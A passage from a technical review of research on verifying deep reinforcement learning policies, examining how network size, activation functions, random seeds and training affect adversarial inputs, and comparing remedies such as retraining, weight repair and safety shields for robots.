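Other researchers have measured this kind of error directly. *VESPA* (2026), a study on verifying decision-tree policies, covers 2,737 regions of starting states for which the verifier could not prove that the policy reaches its goal. Simulating 1,024 runs from each region revealed a real failure in 2,698 regions, so loose ranges could have affected at most 39. Corsi and colleagues report no such check. A simpler check would be to draw a million random inputs from the checked range for each network and count the violations. At a violation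 rate of 0.1%, this would find about 1,000, enough to estimate the rate to within a few per cent without using intervals.

#### Evidence from other kinds of networks

Studies of much larger networks often find the opposite trend. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents image classifiers whose outputs provably cannot change by more than their inputs do. Their certified accuracy is the share of images they classify correctly and provably still would after any change to the image up to a set size. Making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and increasing its depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%.

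Much of that gain comes from the larger networks being better classifiers in general. The widest network also classified more unaltered images correctly (51.7% against 40.5%), so the share of correct answers with a guarantee barely changed, from 57% to 58%. With more layers, that share fell from 73% to 57%. Larger networks were therefore more accurate, but their correct answers were no harder to overturn. Better accuracy matters less in Jumping World, which a 2×32 network can already learn fairly well.

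*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks on image models succeed about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in model size. The attacks include random perturbations and geometric masks, so this average is not closely comparable to the results of a verifier's search for every bad input. But *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes the advantage of larger models as weak. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares language-based reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack worked better as model size increased.

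Evidence from reinforcement learning is scarcer. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) enlarged an auxiliary network, which helps train the policy but is not the policy itself, from two layers of 64 neurons to two layers of 256. This raised average returns by roughly 40 to 120% when noise disturbed the agent's actions. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is more relevant because it tested trained game-playing policies on noisy images. Smaller models generally handled heavy noise better, but size mostly made little difference under light noise.

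Preferring small networks is reasonable for small control tasks, but the study does not establish it as a general rule. A better argument for them is that they are much easier to verify. The Adversarial Rate also ranges from 0.8 to 2.8% among PPO robots with identical architectures, so size is not the main source of variation here. Training several seeds and checking each one might reduce the rate as much as shrinking the network would.

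### Activation functions

Each hidden neuron applies an activation function to the weighted sum of its inputs. The basic networks use ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Leaky ReLU shrinks them instead, and swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped curves that map any number into a fixed range. Corsi and colleagues compared the five best-performing seeds for each function, leaving out sigmoid because its models never reached the required success rate.

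| Activation | Jumping World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.05 ± 0.02% | 1.85 ± 0.54% |
| Tanh | 0.11 ± 0.04% | 1.05 ± 0.98% |
| Swish | 0.02 ± 0.02% | 2.84 ± 0.13% |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.03 ± 0.01% | 1.66 ± 0.24% |

The ranking of activation functions by Adversarial Rate almost reverses between the two tasks. Swish has the lowest rate on the grid task and the highest on the robot task, and tanh shows the opposite pattern. Corsi and his coauthors conclude that there is no clear correlation between activation function and Adversarial Rate, and advise choosing whichever function earns the most reward without considering the rate.

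The first conclusion is right if it means that no activation function is best on every task, but the advice does not follow from it. In Jumping World, the Adversarial Rate of tanh networks is more than five times that of swish networks, a bigger ratio than between the smallest and largest networks. On the robot, swish is clearly worse than leaky ReLU, even allowing for the spreads. The choice of activation function may well matter for a given task, and one cannot predict how from another task, which is a reason to measure the Adversarial Rate before choosing.

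### Model selection

The authors say they kept only Jumping World models with a success rate of at least 95%, so that poor training could not explain the adversarial inputs. But four of the five seeds in the results have success rates of 91 to 94%. Averaging over snapshots cannot explain this, because models that all score at least 95% cannot average 91%. Perhaps the authors used one test to select the models and reported results from another. For the robot, they give the cutoff as 95% in one place and 94% in another, and the table fits the lower figure.

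The discrepancy weakens the argument the cutoff was meant to support. A policy that gets stuck in a loop in up to 9% of runs on an easy task has not fully learned it, and some of its adversarial inputs may be mistakes that more training would remove. This objection applies less to the robot results, since the two TD3 models with the highest Adversarial Rates also had the highest success rates.

Corsi and colleagues also write that they analysed thousands of agents, but these tables cover only about a hundred models. They may have trained and discarded the others. If so, the averages describe the best performers in each group, and the Adversarial Rates of the rest are unknown. If they used the same 500 episodes to select and test the models, some models may have avoided collisions partly by luck, and the rule of three would then understate how often they fail. Testing the selected models on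 new episodes would remove that doubt.

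## Where the adversarial inputs lie and what can be done about them

Corsi and colleagues find that the unsafe regions, where adversarial inputs are concentrated, differ from model to model and move during training. Engineers therefore cannot verify one policy and use the resulting map of unsafe regions for all the others.

### Differences between seeds

For Jumping World, the authors took five models that differed only in their seed. All had success rates above 95% and no recorded collisions. The authors divided the input space by grid cell, used ProVe to calculate a separate Adversarial Rate for each cell, and drew the results as heat maps. The models had different numbers of adversarial inputs, and their unsafe regions lay in different cells.

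Corsi and his colleagues argue that random obstacles make every cell equally difficult. That may not be quite true of cells at the edge, but the edge is the same for every seed, so it cannot explain why the maps differ.

They also ran a cross-seed test on the robot, starting four models near the adversarial inputs of a fifth (seed 0) and counting collisions.

| Seed | Ordinary starts | Near seed 0's adversarial inputs | Near its own adversarial inputs |
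|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ± 0.7% | 2 ± 0.7% | 17 ± 2.5% |
| 2 | 2 ± 1.3% | 2 ± 1.3% | 21 ± 3.4% |
| 3 | 1 ± 0.4% | 3 ± 0.2% | 20 ± 3.5% |
| 4 | 1 ± 0.9% | 1 ± 0.7% | 19 ± 2.4% |

Corsi and colleagues say that the Collision Rate does not increase near another model's adversarial inputs. That fits seeds 2 and 4, but seed 3's rate rises from 1% to 3%, more than the spreads would explain, so that model may share a few bad inputs with seed 0. The practical conclusion still holds, because verifying one model reveals little about where another will fail. A more direct test would compare the unsafe boxes that ProVe returns for two models and calculate how much of their volume overlaps.

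### Changes during training

Corsi and his co-authors then followed a single Jumping World model through the end of its training. Their text mentions five snapshots, but the figure shows four, taken at updates 440, 460, 480 and 500. The table gives two of the 64 cells and the average of all 64, calculated from the figure. The figure has no unit, so the values are useful only for comparison.

| | 440 | 460 | 480 | 500 |
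|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row, second cell | .069 | .046 | .030 | .029 |
| Second row, seventh cell | .001 | .006 | .020 | .034 |
| Average of all cells | .019 | .010 | .013 | .017 |

At update 440, the bottom two rows held about half the total. By update 500, the highest values were on the right-hand side of the grid. Corsi and colleagues conclude that a few rounds of training can produce "completely different unsafe regions". The figures look more like gradual drift, because neighbouring cells have similar values and the second cell of the bottom row is still among the six worst at the end.

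The average level halved in 20 updates and then climbed most of the way back, so the final model was not the safest. Someone who verified all four snapshots would have kept the one from update 460.

In 2021, Corsi and colleagues had already seen safety fluctuate in this way when they tracked the share of safe inputs while training a wheeled robot and a robot arm. The share was high at first, apparently because an untrained agent stays still or moves around one spot. It dipped and then rose with the success rate, but later became unstable and dropped towards the end of training while success stayed high. They attribute this to agents learning shorter and riskier paths to earn more reward.

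That explanation is hard to reconcile with the revised study's claim that adversarial inputs are a property of the network that environmental factors do not seem to influence. If a reward for short paths makes policies less safe, the task does have an influence. The seed comparison cannot rule this out, because a network's starting weights also affect which situations it encounters in training, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Networks trained from different seeds therefore differ in their training experience as well as their starting weights.

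### Why attacks transfer when unsafe regions do not

Huang and colleagues also report a result that looks like the opposite of the cross-seed test. They trained policies to play four Atari games from screen images and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. This method calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the policy's preferred action less likely, then shifts the pixel slightly in that direction. In most games, shifts calculated on one policy significantly reduced another policy's score when added to the images it was shown. These attacks were weaker than attacks calculated on the target itself, and weaker still when the two policies came from different training algorithms.

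In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) transferred attacks between games by calculating a shift from a single image in one game and adding it to every image in another. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task.) Across six games, this lowered agents' scores by 31 to 99% of the difference between their normal score and the score from always choosing the worst action. Random noise of the same size lowered them by 3 to 8%. Those results come from one of two methods for calculating the shift. With the other method, the transferred shift did no more damage than noise in three of the six games, so the games appear to share adversarial features, but not consistently.

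These findings are compatible with the cross-seed test because an attack is a change to an input, while an unsafe region is a set of inputs. Suppose two policies each have one input, x. The first chooses the forbidden action when x is above 0.65, and the second does so when x is above 0.9. Raising x pushes both towards a mistake, so an attack that adds 0.3 to a reading of 0.62 brings it to 0.92 and fools both. But an unaltered reading of 0.7 is adversarial only for the first policy. The cross-seed test checks whether policies share adversarial readings, so it would miss a shared direction of attack.

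The inputs also differ greatly in size. The robot receives 17 numbers, while an Atari policy in the 2017 experiments receives four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or about 28,000 numbers, and tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Bad starting positions rarely carry over from one robot model to another, but an attack designed on one model might. One could test this by calculating a small shift in the lidar readings for the seed 0 model and applying it to the other four.

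### Changing the policy

Several remedies try to remove adversarial inputs by changing the policy. One retrains the policy from starting points near the inputs a verifier found, so that it gets more training where it fails. A 2022 method by Yang and colleagues alternates between finding unsafe regions and retraining on them. Corsi and colleagues object that this method gives no formal guarantee and that fixing one region may only move the problem elsewhere.

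The first objection matters less if engineers verify the policy again after each round, because a proof that the policy never breaks a rule holds regardless of how the policy was trained. The second is plausible but untested, since the snapshots come from ordinary training, not from training aimed at the unsafe regions.

Other methods repair the network by editing its weights until known bad inputs give acceptable outputs. According to Corsi and colleagues, most of these methods are designed for classifiers and are poorly suited to many DRL policies, because those policies learn probabilities over actions. Editing the weights can also change the network's outputs for other inputs, since the same weights process them all.

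Constrained reinforcement learning limits averages, such as the expected number of collisions, so a policy can stay within the limits and still fail on rare inputs. Corsi and colleagues suggest adding a low Adversarial Rate to the training objectives. This would target rare failures directly, but training would have to recalculate the rate many times, and even one exact calculation can be slow.

Adversarial training exposes the policy to disturbed inputs, or penalises it when a small disturbance would change its action. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined Atari policies trained with such a penalty. They were still sensitive to parts of their input images, but not the same parts as ordinary policies. In two of the three games compared, their sensitivity also varied much more from one moment to the next. In the 2021 experiments, shifts calculated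 on an ordinary policy caused 40 to 100% of the possible loss in adversarially trained policies playing the same game. A 2024 workshop paper, *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning is Neither Robust Nor Safe*, reports that ordinary policies generalise better than adversarially trained ones and cope better with natural changes to their observations.

This is a serious criticism of adversarial training for image-based policies. It applies less to small robot policies, because a policy can react strongly to small changes without having a large volume of rule-breaking inputs. Adversarial training might still lower a robot's Adversarial Rate, and ProVe could measure whether it does.

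### Looking up unsafe inputs

The alternative is to leave the policy as it is and catch its mistakes while it runs. The 2021 ProVe paper proposes a simple controller for this. ProVe has already listed the boxes in which the policy breaks a rule, so the controller can check at every step whether the current input lies in one of them.

This approach works only if the controller can search the list quickly enough. The robot arm in the 2021 experiments takes about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by two degrees. Searching the whole list always took less time than that at the low violation rates of the arm's trained policies, but Corsi and colleagues calculated that at a rate of about 12% it would take about 1.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times too long. A tree search might help. ProVe creates its boxes by repeated halving, so a controller could store the cuts as a tree and follow them to the right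 box without reading the whole list.

The controller also needs a safe action to replace the forbidden one. In Jumping World, that could be any move towards a free cell, but a robot that must obey several rules may have no obvious alternative.

### Verification-guided shielding

A shield supplies the replacement action that the look-up controller lacks. Engineers write the rules in a formal logic, and software builds the shield from them. The policy can be a black box because the shield deals only with the action the policy proposes.

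The usual drawback is that the shield has to run at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting slowdown in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One of their tests was Particle World, a navigation task with eight inputs in which the agent can move any distance up to a limit. A full shield removed all collisions but made decisions take 31 to 40 times as long, although it changed only 5 to 11% of actions.

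Their solution is to find out in advance where the policy is safe and switch the shield off there:

1. ε-ProVe, the sampling-based tool, divides the input space into regions that appear safe and regions that do not.
2. Marabou checks every region that appears safe. If it finds a violation, the region joins the unsafe group.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions, of which Particle World had about 60,000 on average, into a much smaller number of larger ones. These may include some safe inputs, which costs time but does not reduce safety.
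4. A solver simplifies the formula that describes the unsafe regions.
5. While the agent runs, the system checks whether the current input is in an unsafe region and uses the shield only if it is.

The second step provides the guarantee and takes most of the preparation time, at 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. The final speed tests left out the fourth step because checking the simplified formula was slightly slower than checking the regions directly.

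| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with the guided shield active | 29–45% | 1–62% |
| Slowdown with a full shield | 31–40 times | 4.4–4.8 times |
| Slowdown with the guided shield | 13–22 times | 1.5–3.6 times |
| Reduction in slowdown | 41–65% | 21–71% |

The savings are substantial, but the Mapless Navigation results lack the full guarantee because Corsi and colleagues skipped the Marabou check there to save time and relied on ε-ProVe's samples. In Particle World, where they did run the check, the guided shield still slows decisions considerably. The slowdown may be acceptable in absolute terms, since the policy has only 32 hidden neurons and runs very quickly by itself.

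The shield also seems to replace more actions than necessary. It replaced 5 to 11% of the Particle World agents' actions, but the same agents had collision rates of only 0.2 to 0.6% without it. Its rules may be too strict, or shielded agents may stay beside obstacles and trigger it repeatedly.

### Shields that always have a safe action

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) observed that kind of lingering in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at the L4DC conference in 2025. Their main concern, however, was that in some situations no action satisfies all of a shield's rules, even though each rule may be reasonable by itself.

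They therefore require a shield to be realizable, meaning that for every possible observation and every state of the shield's memory, at least one action obeys all the rules. A solver checks this before deployment. Testing is a poor substitute, since one set of rules never left the agent without a safe action in 500 test episodes, even though the solver showed that it could.

On a robot navigation task, four trained or partly trained policies collided in 1 to 4% of runs without a shield. Adding a shield prevented all collisions and hardly changed the success rates. The researchers also removed the lidar readings from one policy, which then crashed in 78% of runs. The shield, which could still use the lidar, prevented those crashes, but many runs ended with the robot moving back and forth until time ran out. Kim and colleagues added a rule against repeating the same action in the same place,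 and had the shield choose the safe action closest to the policy's own. Together, these changes raised the success rate of the policy without lidar from 40 to 69%.

About 1% of the blinded policy's runs still ended in a collision under the extended shield. Corsi and his coauthors attribute these collisions to what the robot cannot detect and say that more lidar beams would prevent them. An obstacle between two beams can therefore cause a crash. Calculating replacement actions in real time remains an open problem.

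### Shields for changing surroundings

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it goes, so a shield built for one layout soon becomes outdated. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues address this in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (accepted at ATVA, 2025) by preparing one small shield for each possible obstacle. Preparing one for every combination would be impractical, because 20 possible obstacles already give about a million combinations.

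When the robot detects several obstacles, the system combines their shields and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave some states with no permitted action, so the system also forbids actions that could lead to those states, and repeats the process until no dead ends remain. The shield treats everything beyond sensor range as unsafe to cover obstacles the robot has not yet seen. The robot can always stay within the visible area until a new shield is ready.

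The robot never broke a safety rule in the experiments, which the design guarantees as long as the model of the robot's movement is correct. Preparation took a few minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than building a new shield from scratch. A few seconds per step is still slow for a moving robot, and the method assumes that obstacles don't move.

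These shields need a model of how the environment responds to actions. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which cites the paper by Kim and colleagues, is about learning such a model. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) also cover probabilistic shields, which generally limit the chance of harm instead of ruling it out.

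### Local shields

The 2025 shields do not need a map of a policy's adversarial inputs, but such a map can save computing time, and Corsi and colleagues end the revised study by proposing this use. If the adversarial inputs form one contiguous region, a local shield could intervene only there, but if they are scattered, it would have to cover much more of the input space. Verification-guided shielding already works similarly.

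The Jumping World snapshots suggest that position alone would be a poor basis for deciding when to switch on a local shield. At update 500, nearly every cell contained some adversarial inputs, and the worst cell had only about twice the average, so a shield that switched on by cell would be active almost everywhere. Keeping the shield off whenever the sensors detect no obstacle could save more time, but a full shield in Jumping World would need only four simple rules and take almost no time to run.

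Local shields make more sense for robots with many rules and slow shields, provided that the map matches the policy in use. Unsafe regions can move within 20 updates, so even a short round of retraining would require a new map before the shield could safely switch off anywhere.
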